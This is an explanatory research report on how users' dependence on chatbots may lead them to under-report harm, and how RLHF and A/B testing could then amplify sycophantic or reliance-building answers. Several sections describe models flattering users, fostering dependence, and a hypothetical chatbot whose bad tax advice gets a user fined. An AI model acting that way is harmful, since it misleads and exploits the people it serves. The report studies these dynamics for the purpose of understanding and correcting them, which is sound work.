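# How user dependence on an AI service distorts the feedback used to train it

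## How user feedback becomes training data

Companies that run chatbots train new models partly on user feedback, which consists of ratings, comparisons and complaints. They also use it to decide which version to release. In doing so, they assume that people whom a chatbot has served badly will generally tell them. But people who depend on the service, or who fear the consequences of criticising it, may not. If they report less harm than they suffer, training could make the harmful behaviour more common.

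In a hypothetical case, a self-employed cleaner uses a chatbot every day for her invoices and receipts and, most evenings, for company. She follows its advice and deducts an expense that the rules don't allow, and months later the tax office fines her. When she tells the chatbot, it apologizes warmly and drafts an appeal, and she clicks the thumbs-up under the draft. The company receives the same click whether the draft was good, she was being polite, or she couldn't imagine running the business without the chatbot and didn't want to think badly of it.

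### From the click to a changed model

Chatbot companies mostly ask for ratings in two ways. Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one.

Training involves far more answers than people could ever judge, so the company first trains a second model to predict their judgements. This is the preference model, and its scores stand in for human opinion from then on. For side-by-side choices the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

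P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(uA-uB)))

uA and uB are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose A is reassuring and scores 2, while B is cautious and scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that about 73% of people will choose A. It would predict 50% for a gap of 0 and about 95% for a gap of 3.

Training works backward from choices to scores. Each time someone picks A over B, the procedure raises A's score and lowers B's, and the change is larger when the current scores made that choice seem less likely. When A's score is 1 point higher than B's, a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, so the scores settle where the predicted share of votes matches the observed share. The scores therefore reflect what people chose, whatever their reasons. Because only the gap between scores matters, an answer can score high by being preferred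 to the alternative, even if both answers are harmful.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer instead of comparing two, so it needs a slightly different model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built one for its Meta AI chatbot, using the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to an answer. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in its million training examples to give the model enough hearts to learn from. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest question, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. The team then trained the model to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart.

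This scheme records a lack of feedback as a 0. If a company treated thumbs ratings the same way, the cleaner's appeal draft would enter the data as a 1. The bad tax advice, which she never rated, would enter as a 0, if at all, the same as many harmless answers that nobody rated.

The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot model writes answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Han and colleagues drew four answers per prompt, trained towards the best of them, and applied a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. As is usual, their reward combined several scores. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by models trained on expert annotators' judgements. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or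 0.3 in three otherwise identical runs.

When Meta tested the three versions on live users, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the one with none. The version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more, but its tone also became noticeably bubblier and its helpfulness score dropped. So a modest weight on a click that users make once in a thousand messages is enough to change how a model talks. The experiment measured which answers people liked, but did not examine whether those people depended on the chatbot or were afraid to criticise it.

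The last step is deciding whether to release the new version. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to one random group of users and the current version to another, and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use in such tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail for the AI characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically received 10% of the traffic, and the comparison covered one week. The main measures were how regularly people used the characters and how much active users engaged with them. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch outperformed the version they were tested against.

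User feedback can therefore enter as a reward in training, as a test at the end, and in between. Han and colleagues found that, across ten past versions of the model, the average predicted-heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts, and they recommended using the score as one check before any release. None of these checks would have caught the cleaner's fine, which arrived months after the advice. In a one-week test, her continued daily use would count in the new version's favour.

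### Users and paid raters

For most of its history, RLHF has relied on paid raters, who compare answers according to written guidelines. Unlike the cleaner, these raters need the chatbot only for the rating work, so they are largely free of the pressure that dependence might put on a rating. But they also never get the fine or see most of the other consequences of the advice, so they have to guess from the text whether it was any good.

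Researchers disagree about whether to prefer feedback from users or from annotators. Han and colleagues argued that expert annotators do not represent the people who actually use a chatbot. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feedback tools in 32 products, also described users' feedback as cheaper, richer in context and potentially more representative. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, took their main reward from trained annotators. They judged models of user behaviour unsuitable as a direct reward because users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, or to click it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team still used predicted thumbs-ups to help rank candidate answers for inclusion in the training set.

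Annotators' judgements are an imperfect standard too. In the same study, three annotators judged which answer in each pair was more engaging. A preference model trained on these judgements predicted a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time when all three agreed.

How far the leading developers now rely on each group is mostly unknown. Under the EU's AI Act every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content, on a template that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes. These summaries establish that user data goes in, and little more:

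- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs. It also lists data from vendors and experienced professionals. It does not mention ratings, although OpenAI has confirmed that thumbs data was one reward signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it soon withdrew.
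- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, is more explicit: if a user sends feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons, the chat may go into training. It also mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", without identifying whose preferences. For the older Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as using data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in.
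- Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data and user data side by side.
- Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark, answers "Yes" to the question of whether the company trained the model on users' interactions with it.

Developers can also use a model's judgement in place of a person's, by writing down principles, showing the model two answers and having it pick the one that fits them better. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document of this kind. It describes intended values and behaviour, and the company says it plays "a crucial role" in training. Anthropic (2026) lists alignment with those values as a goal of the training its autumn models received after pretraining. OpenAI discloses that it used several of its earlier models to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. But "synthetic data" covers everything from practice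 problems to AI-written judgements, and the summaries do not distinguish between them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of conversations with Claude whose first two authors work at Anthropic, says that training had moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that such feedback "continues to play a central role". This is probably the best short description available. Neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's gives the number of user ratings or their weight in the reward. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the Dublin research group AIAL, graded both summaries D+ for usefulness and found no summary for 46 models that needed one. An outsider can show that users' clicks feed into the model, but cannot work out how much they affect it.

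### What counts as dependence

A user depends on a service when losing access to it would do that user serious harm. The harm can be practical, as when the cleaner's invoices and records all run through the chatbot, or emotional, as when her evening conversations with it are the only ones she has. Institutions can also impose dependence. If a benefits office takes claims only through a chatbot, every claimant depends on it, even those who detest it. These users also have the clearest reason to fear complaining, since the office that reads the complaint may also decide their claim.

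Sharma and colleagues graded something close to the first two forms. On their scale, a person with no dependency treats the AI as one tool among many and functions normally without it. A person with moderate dependency has difficulty functioning and feels distress when it is unavailable, and a person with severe dependency cannot get through the day without it. The grade depends on how the person copes without access, so long or heavy use does not count by itself. The scale's weakness is that a model assigns the grade from a single conversation. It would probably find no dependency in someone who relies on a chatbot for work but never mentions it.

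Frequent use is a poor substitute for this definition, since the benefits claimant may use the chatbot only twice a year. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent. More frequent users tended to feel more dependent, but the rank correlation was 0.53, which leaves considerable room for heavy users who don't feel dependent and lighter users who do. Participants described dependence as a combination of chronic use, efficiency and delegating tasks to the chatbot. Those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, so a study that finds no effect of "dependence" may have sorted people by the wrong scale.

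Trust also differs from dependence, because a person can believe a chatbot's advice without needing the chatbot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, coded the two separately. Emotional dependence occurred together with harm to the user 25 times, and trust in the companion's judgement did so 21 times. Dependence also differs from satisfaction. One participant in the study was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

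Researchers cannot use ratings to tell which of these states a user is in, because the effect of dependence on ratings is what they are trying to establish. A generous rating could also be explained by sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Many people like sycophancy, and someone who doesn't need a chatbot at all may still give flattery a thumbs-up. Evidence that users reward sycophantic answers is therefore not by itself evidence that dependence distorts their feedback.

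### Understated compared with what

To say that feedback understates harm is to compare it with some other measure of the harm. Three are in use.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs of users' own later judgement, such as users who had sent a message that the chatbot drafted and afterwards wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They say their figures are probably a lower bound, because a person who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

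The second is an outcome measured independently of the user's opinion, such as the fine, a blood test, or a score on a loneliness questionnaire. The third is an expert's assessment of the answer. A tax adviser could have spotted the cleaner's problem that day, before the fine.

The outcome, an expert's judgment and the user's own later opinion can disagree, and not only in unusual cases. The outcome doesn't always reflect whether the advice was sound or reckless. If the tax office had never checked, the outcome would have been fine, but the adviser would still have called the answer wrong. The cleaner might say a year later that the chatbot was worth a fine because of the bookkeeping it had saved her, and an expert who had seen only the tax answer would have no basis for contradicting her. OpenAI had a similar disagreement over the GPT-4o update, when some of its expert testers felt that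 the model was slightly off but the users who tried it liked it.

Timing also complicates the comparison. A thumbs-up on the day of the tax advice would have been an honest mistake, because the cleaner did not yet know of any harm. Dependence or fear can explain her feedback only if she knows of or suspects the harm and the feedback still does not show it. Her later judgement may also be unreliable, because if she still relies on the chatbot when someone asks her, whatever softened her rating may soften her answer.

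## How dependence could hide harm from the training signal

The cleaner's fine can reach the company as a complaint only if she realises something went wrong, blames the chatbot, decides to say so, and is still a user by then. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a well-known paper in the sociology of law, calls the first three steps naming, blaming and claiming. It treats all three as subjective and unstable, since people change their minds about whether they were wronged and by whom. A thumbs-down is a much smaller act than a lawsuit, but it depends on the same steps, and dependence could affect each of them.

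### The steps from harm to report

People can't report harm they don't notice. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warned that this limits even well-designed surveys of people's grievances, because many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded". Dependence matters once a user has a hint of the harm, such as when the cleaner hears from a friend that the expense looks odd. She can look up the rule or let it go, and looking it up might show her that she can't trust a tool she still needs.

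Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two beliefs that clash. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, argued that people reduce the discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. The cleaner relies on this chatbot to run her business, and she now has evidence that it gives bad tax advice. She would have to rebuild her bookkeeping to stop relying on it, so although she has noticed the harm, she is more likely to blame it on an obscure rule or on how she described the expense. Someone who opens the chatbot twice a month could simply conclude that it is bad at tax.

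The theory makes a different prediction when an institution imposes the dependence. People feel dissonance mainly about things they chose, so a benefits claimant who didn't choose the office's chatbot has no need to think well of it and can blame it freely. If claimants still report little harm, fear or the effort of reporting is the more likely reason.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, built a mathematical model of a user who repeatedly chooses between options, each with its own success rate. The user registers every success, but the more confident they are that an option works, the more likely they are to mistake a failure for a success. An unbiased user following the same strategy would come to choose the best option nearly all the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that the biased user has some chance of settling permanently on a worse option and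 never registering a failure. The theorem is about confidence, so it applies to dependence only to the extent that needing a service makes people more confident that it works.

Dissonance changes what a person believes about an event, but dependence might also change what the person wants. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour as a model for adaptive preferences, which shrink to fit what a person can get. The cleaner may have begun by wanting correct tax advice. After a year in which the chatbot has been quick, kind and sometimes wrong, she may want it only to be quick and kind. If so, her thumbs-up is sincere, and a promise of anonymity would not change it.

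Her feedback understates the harm if the fine is the measure, but it may not if her own opinion is, and a company that overrules her opinion is claiming to know better than she does what is good for her. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes that a language model estimate how likely each human judgement is to be biased, so that training can take this into account, but acknowledges that the method risks paternalism when the model decides what is true "despite explicit feedback". Some lowered expectations are also reasonable, such as those of a user who has learned that chatbots are unreliable on tax and now uses one only for invoices. A rough test is whether users would keep the preference if an equally convenient alternative became available, but few face that choice while someone is measuring their preferences.

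A user who has noticed the harm and blames the chatbot still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the trouble. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman observed that complaining typically takes time, effort and perhaps money, while he saw leaving as mostly no burden unless the customer is loyal. A thumbs-down takes a second, so the effort matters more for written complaints. But dependence may also make users worry about the consequences of complaining. A benefits claimant may expect the office to hold a complaint against them, and a person who confides in an AI companion may worry that a report will lead the company to alter it or take it away. A single report rarely changes a model, and any improvement also reaches users who kept quiet, so each user gains so little from reporting that even a slight worry could outweigh it.

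Independent users who get a bad answer can quickly switch to a rival, and the company sees only that some accounts have become inactive. Dependent users are more likely to still be using the service when the harm comes to light, so at this step dependence makes a report more likely. Over time, however, user attrition leaves the service with the people it serves well and the people who can't leave, and the company learns from their ratings.

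### How small differences multiply

An invented example shows how the steps combine. A chatbot has 10,000 conversations with independent users and 10,000 with dependent users, and it does harm in 2% of the first group and 6% of the second. Independent users notice 80% of the harms, blame the chatbot for 75% of those they notice, and report 10% of those they blame it for. Dependent users notice 50% of the harms, blame the chatbot for 50% of those they notice, and report 4% of those they blame it for.

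| | Independent users | Dependent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms | 200 | 600 |
| Harms that the user notices | 160 | 300 |
| Harms that the user blames on the chatbot | 120 | 150 |
| Harms that the user reports | 12 | 6 |

The dependent users are harmed three times as often as the independent users but file half as many reports. Independent users are 1.6 times as likely to notice a harm, 1.5 times as likely to blame the chatbot for it and 2.5 times as likely to report it. Multiplied together, these modest differences make a harm six times as likely to reach the company, with a 6% chance for independent users and a 1% chance for dependent users. The harm rate among dependent users would have to double to 12% before they filed as many reports as the independent users.

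Attrition would narrow the gap in reports between the two groups, but not the gap in harm. If half of the independent users who would have complained left before the harm was discovered, their 12 reports would also fall to 6, and the chatbot would look equally safe for both groups.

The miscount could also steer training toward more harm. Suppose a new version of the chatbot made independent users dependent, with the harm and reporting rates in the table. Harm would triple, but complaints in an A/B test would halve, so a company that used complaints to choose between versions would release the new one. If the company knew each group's chance of reporting a harm, it could divide that group's reports by that chance and recover the true figures of 200 and 600. This is the idea behind reweighting. The example supplies those chances, but a real company would have to estimate them.

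### Exit and voice

The example assumes that dependent users are less willing to report. Hirschman's 1970 theory of how customers respond when a service gets worse can be used to argue for this, but it also supports a reasonable argument that dependent users should be more willing. In his theory, customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of improving the service, which he called voice.

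Where leaving and complaining are substitutes, people who can't leave can only complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway. The customers who would have pressed it to improve sent their goods by lorry instead. On this reasoning, a user whose whole business runs through one chatbot should complain more than a casual user, who will just try another.

But a complaint is also an implied threat to leave. If the provider knows that the customer has nowhere to go, it loses nothing by ignoring the complaint, and a customer who understands this won't bother to make one. James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, derived a different prediction from each argument. If complaining is simply a substitute for leaving, complaints should be most common where people have no alternative and become rarer as alternatives multiply. If complaining depends on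 a credible threat to leave, complaints should be rare where people have no alternative, peak where they have one, and decline again as leaving becomes easier than complaining.

They tested both patterns on 1,528 adults in the UK. Participants read that their doctor's practice, once outstanding, had declined sharply, and that an independent inspector had confirmed it. They were randomly assigned to read that there were zero, one or four other practices within five miles. They then rated how likely they were to complain, alone or with other patients. The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to either kind of complaint, or to how effective participants expected complaining to be. Long-standing patients did not respond differently from others.

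The experiment was a fair test of one part of dependence, the lack of an alternative, but it did not measure fear or emotional attachment. The scenario was also hypothetical, so a patient risked nothing by saying they would complain. And because it told participants that the service had declined and whose fault it was, they did not have to notice the decline or assign blame themselves, which are the steps that dissonance and adaptive preferences would affect. The null result still weakens the claim that lacking an alternative is enough by itself to change people's willingness to complain.

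In the second half of the experiment, half of the participants read that the doctor's practice had accepted that its service had declined and was working to improve it. The others read that it had not responded. The response raised satisfaction by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and among those who had an alternative it lowered the intention to leave by 1.1 points, even though the scenario reported no actual improvement. If an acknowledgement and a promise had this effect for a doctor's practice, a chatbot's warm apology might well earn a thumbs-up from the cleaner, even for a conversation that began with a fine.

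Lost leverage seems a weak reason for users of a mass-market chatbot to stay silent. One person's threat to leave hardly matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, whether or not that person could actually leave. The argument fits the benefits office better, since its claimants stay however angry they are.

The clearest case of dependent chatbot users protesting came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical purposes, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Very few described moving to a rival. Drawing on Hirschman, Lai attributes this to users' belief that their companion existed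 only inside that model, which left protest as their only option. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

So people who depend on a chatbot can complain loudly and successfully, but these users were complaining that the company had taken the model away. Most people who depend on a service will speak up about losing it, but they may say little about harm that it does them. A company that relies on the complaints it hears will then conclude that it should keep the model as it was. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and a study of people who posted cannot show how many dependent users had something else to say and didn't say it. Hirschman himself later described situations in which the burden of voice becomes a benefit. A public campaign among people who share a loss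 may be one, but a private report that a companion's advice went wrong offers no such reward.

### Which biases reach the model

When users don't report harm, it is missing from the feedback data. Dependence could also distort the ratings users do give, and whether that distortion carries over into the trained model depends on its form.

Take leniency first. Suppose a dependent user scores every answer c points higher than other people would. When this user compares answers A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the scores:

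(uA + c) - (uB + c) = uA - uB

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that comparisons determine the learned scores only up to an added constant. If a user is equally lenient toward two answers, the leniency therefore cancels when they compare them, however large it is, and does not distort the training signal.

Thumbs data has no such protection, because each click concerns one answer and the company pools clicks from different people. For example, an ordinary user might give a thumbs-up half the time to both a warm answer and a plain one of equal quality. Lenient users add 1 to the score of either answer, which raises its thumbs-up rate to 73%. If 80% of the ratings for warm answers come from lenient users, perhaps because they are the ones who chat in the evenings, warm answers get a thumbs-up 68% of the time. If only 20% of the ratings for plain answers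 come from lenient users, plain answers get one 55% of the time. A preference model trained without data on who clicked will attribute the difference to warmth. If both kinds of answer had drawn the same mix of raters, leniency would have raised both rates equally.

Random assignment in an A/B test gives each version a similar share of dependent users at the start. The shares will diverge during the test if one version makes more users dependent, and therefore more lenient in their feedback.

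A liking for one kind of answer has a different effect because it raises only one of the two scores. Suppose a frank answer tells the cleaner to check the deduction with an adviser and explains how to check it herself next time, while a reliance-building answer assures her that she can leave all of that to the chatbot. Suppose also that the frank answer has a utility of 0 and the reliance-building one has a utility of -0.5, which dependent users raise by 1.5 to 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, dependent users choose the reliance-building answer 73% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 38% of the time.

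What the model learns then depends on what share of the comparisons comes from dependent users. If they supply 10%, the reliance-building answer wins 41% of all comparisons. If they supply 40%, it wins 52%. It wins a majority once their share exceeds about 35%.

Attrition can change which answer wins even if no user's preferences change. Suppose dependent users start as a quarter of all users and everyone compares answers equally often. The frank answer wins 53% of the comparisons. If half of the independent users then leave, dependent users supply 40% of the comparisons, and the reliance-building answer wins most of them overall.

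A margin of 52 to 48 may seem harmless, but training does not preserve it. In the ideal case, as Shapira and colleagues set out, the standard form of RLHF reweights every answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β is how hard the company optimises. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the two answers equally often. A win rate of 52% corresponds to a score gap of 0.076, so the trained model gives the reliance-building answer 68% of the time with a β of 10 and 91% of the time with a β of 30. If dependent users had supplied 10% of the comparisons, the model trained with a β of 10 would have given that answer only 3% of the time. Everyone receives the trained model, including the independent users, who prefer the frank answer 62% of the time.

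That calculation assumes the preference model can't distinguish the two groups. If the conversation reveals that a person is dependent, the model can learn that such people choose the reliance-building answer 73% of the time. Training would then lead the AI to give that answer specifically to people who are already dependent.

Shapira and colleagues checked this amplification in the related case of sycophancy, using public preference models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This supports the mechanism,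 but the study tested a bias toward agreement and did not involve users who depended on an AI.

Shapira and colleagues also conjectured that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. Users nearly always rate answers to their own questions, while a company can ask paid raters to judge answers to other people's questions.

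A preference for answers that build reliance need not be a preference for sycophancy, because an answer can deepen someone's reliance while contradicting everything they have said. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for raters under sustained strain, whose condition may change what they reward whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Training a model to stop agreeing with false claims, the remedy Shapira and colleagues analyse, could therefore leave the preference for reliance-building answers untouched.

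Pooling feedback creates a further problem when dependent users are few and the harm to each is large. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the data omits a circumstance that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. Dependence would be an example. They proved that learning from pooled comparisons then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the others. The score doesn't reflect how much the choice matters to each person. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions, whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training removes the information, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed it.

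Suppose, similarly, that a warning about over-reliance benefits one user in ten by 10 points and annoys the others, a loss of 1 point each. The warning does good on average, by 0.1 points per user, but nine users in ten would prefer the response without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a model fitted to numerical ratings of utility, rather than to comparisons, would recover the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the danger in comparisons as "minority erasure". In this example, the harm persists even though the dependent users judge their own interests correctly, because the other users outnumber them.

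### What each prediction would look like in data

Both of Hirschman's predictions are about the number of complaints per harm, so a count of complaints alone can't show which is right. The 6 reports in the first example could come from 600 harms of which users report 1%, or from 100 harms of which they report 6%. A company that assumed dependent users report harm as readily as everyone else would infer 100 harms and conclude that the chatbot harms them half as much as it harms independent users, when it actually harms them three times as much.

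Biechy and colleagues proved a version of this for a bias that does not vary with what the user believes. In their model, a user who meets failures 6% of the time and overlooks half of them shows the same pattern of choices as an unbiased user who meets failures 3% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long the record. For confirmation bias, which does vary with belief, they left open whether choices alone are enough to reveal the bias.

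A test therefore needs harms identified independently of user feedback, such as answers that experts have found to be wrong. If captive users complain because they can't easily leave, complaints per known harm should be highest among those who would lose most by leaving. The rate should fall when leaving becomes easier, for instance when a rival lets people import their records and chat history. If captive users instead keep quiet because they can't credibly threaten to leave, the rate should rise when a first alternative appears. If attrition hides harm because users leave without complaining, former users who are contacted should describe harms they never reported at the time.

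Researchers should also be able to tell why users stay silent. If users fear the consequences of reporting, they should report more once they can do so anonymously. If the cause is dissonance or adaptive preferences, anonymity should change little, and users should change their opinions of old answers only once they no longer need the service. Among users who do give ratings, those who are merely lenient give more thumbs-ups than other people but choose the same answers from the same pairs, while those who prefer answers that build reliance choose different ones.

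Biechy and colleagues found that a tester can expose a bias that depends on belief by making an option fail several times in a row and watching whether the user gives it up, as an unbiased user would. A company could not ethically do this to someone who relies on its chatbot for tax advice, but chatbots already make mistakes on their own. When experts find a batch of wrong answers, the company can check whether dependent users rated those answers higher than other users did.

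## Experiments on dependence and fear outside AI

A company can't ethically make its chatbot fail in order to see which users forgive it, but psychologists have run a milder version of that test. They randomly assign people to depend more or less on an authority, such as a government, and then ask what they think of it. Economists have tested the effect of fear by giving some workers a way to report abuse that leaves no proof of who complained. None of these experiments involve chatbots, and the psychologists' results contradict each other.

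### Needing the authority you judge

Psychologists call it outcome dependence when one party needs something that another controls. Van der Toorn, Tyler and Jost (2011), in *More than fair*, reported five studies of how it affects people's opinions. Three were field studies in educational, political and legal settings, including one about a water shortage in California. People who depended more on an authority had more trust and confidence in it and were readier to defer to it. This pattern could arise because people come to rely on authorities they already trust, so the researchers added two experiments that randomly assigned participants to high or low dependence. The highly dependent participants saw the authority as more legitimate and were more willing to comply with its further requests. They also judged their outcomes to be more favourable, although both groups had identical outcomes.

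That last result most closely resembles a distorted rating. It is as if the cleaner and a casual user received the same answer and the cleaner rated it higher because she needed the chatbot more. In the researchers' analysis, dependence led people to see the authority as more legitimate, and therefore to judge its decisions more kindly. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main finding, because the researchers randomised dependence but not legitimacy. The data could look much the same if dependence had raised people's opinion of everything about the authority.

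Their explanation was system justification, the theory that people want to see the arrangements they live under as fair. *A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) recounts that Jost and Mahzarin Banaji first proposed it to explain why disadvantaged people share negative stereotypes of themselves. Researchers later extended it to judgements of fairness and legitimacy in general. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* gives one reason dependence might trigger the motive. People with little power lack a sense of control, and trusting whoever has control can restore some of it.

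Cognitive dissonance gives benefits claimants no need to think well of the office's chatbot, but system justification predicts that being trapped should make them defend it more. *Social psychological perspectives on the legitimation of social inequality* (Costa-Lopes, Dovidio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Laurin, Shepherd and Kay that supports this prediction. Participants who came to believe that leaving their country was extremely difficult defended its social system more strongly, even on matters unrelated to emigration, such as inequality between men and women.

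Mazepus and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Fairness matters when responding to disasters*, tested the same prediction about dependence and got the opposite result. They gave 2,677 students in the Netherlands, France, Poland, Ukraine and Russia a story about a flood in their region. In the high-dependence version, the flood had damaged the student's family's house and left them short of food and other essentials. In the low-dependence version, the family had lost only a car they used at weekends. The story also varied whether the government compensated the family, consulted the victims, and helped everyone in need. Students then rated the government from 1 to 7 on seven statements, such as "I would trust this government".

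Dependence on government compensation lowered students' average rating of the government from 3.97 to 3.74. The effect was small, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside) of 0.008. The figure for distributing aid fairly was 0.118, about fifteen times as large. Dependence significantly lowered ratings in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Russia, but made no detectable difference in France and Poland. The drop appeared only among students whose family got no compensation.

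### Why the results clash

The result may be partly explained by the flood being imaginary. A student who reads about a ruined house goes home to an intact one, and doesn't need a comforting belief about the government. Mazepus and van Leeuwen acknowledge that their story did not reproduce the dependence that low-status people live with every day. But the use of hypothetical scenarios can't be the whole explanation, because one has also produced the opposite result.

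Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Social Justice and Public Cooperation Intention*, had 320 Chinese students imagine that a district government was handing out money to graduates. In the high-dependence version, the city had given the district full authority over the plan, while in the low-dependence version, the city was watching closely and could change it. Students in the high-dependence version trusted the district more and were more willing to support a loan fund it proposed afterwards, by about 1.1 points on a 5-point scale. This also counts against an explanation considered by Mazepus and van Leeuwen, that the effect of dependence is specific to North America.

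How each team created dependence probably matters more. Zhang and Zhou varied how much control the authority had, while Mazepus and van Leeuwen varied how badly people needed help. Greater need also makes a refusal more hurtful, which would explain why dependence lowered ratings only when the government refused to pay. Mazepus and van Leeuwen's comparison group was also flawed, because some students may have expected an insurer rather than the government to replace a car.

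Zhang and Zhou's manipulation is also confounded. A city that gives a district full authority in effect vouches for it, while close oversight may reflect the city's doubts. Students could have trusted the district with full authority more for that reason, without feeling any need to justify its power over them.

Whether people consider the arrangement fair may also determine the direction in which dependence influences them. *Trust as a mechanism of system justification* reports an experiment with a trust game, in which one player chooses how far to trust a partner with money. When the inequality between players seemed legitimate, those with the lower income trusted their richer partners more than the richer players trusted them. The difference disappeared when the inequality seemed illegitimate. This fits the flood experiment reasonably well, since people who depended on a government that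 could afford to help but refused had little reason to see its conduct as justified.

Later work has not settled the matter. Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015), in *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, found that US employees who depended more on their job financially tended to see their supervisor as more legitimate. In two experiments, prompting people to feel powerless made them justify the social system more. Friesen, Laurin and colleagues (2018), in *System justification*, a review by researchers who work on the theory, list dependence and inescapability among the circumstances that affect how much people justify a system. However, Mazepus and van Leeuwen cite large surveys in which income, education and social class had no substantial relation to trust in authorities, or not the relation the theory predicts. Those surveys measured status, though, and a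 person can have low status without depending on the authority.

All of these follow-ups changed the authority, the way of creating dependence and the measure of approval together, so it's unclear which change mattered. Dependence probably has no fixed effect on approval. It seems more likely to make people judge an authority less harshly when they regard it as legitimate, and to make them angrier at one that lets them down when they need it. The #Keep4o protest looks like an example of that anger.

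The cleaner's position is different because the chatbot rarely refuses her anything, but harms her while helping her. The closest condition in the flood experiment is the one where the government paid, and dependence produced neither anger nor leniency there. The 2011 experiments predict that she would be lenient. But neither team asked participants about an authority whose help had caused harm.

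### Flatter judgements

Zhang and Zhou's experiment also found that how well the district treated students made less difference to support for its fund among those who were highly dependent. This could matter for training whether dependence raises or lowers average feedback. Half of the students read that the district would pass on 90% of the money to graduates, and the other half read that it would pass on only 10%. The published analysis of variance implies that the generous offer raised support by about 0.9 points among the less dependent students but by only about 0.3 points among the highly dependent ones. A real veto over the district's share of the money raised support by about 1.3 points in the less dependent group and 0.5 in the highly dependent group. Highly dependent students were more supportive overall.

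Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found a similar pattern in two experiments. People usually judge a procedure to be fairer when the authority lets them state their opinion, but this made less difference to people who depended strongly on the authority. The researchers suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views.

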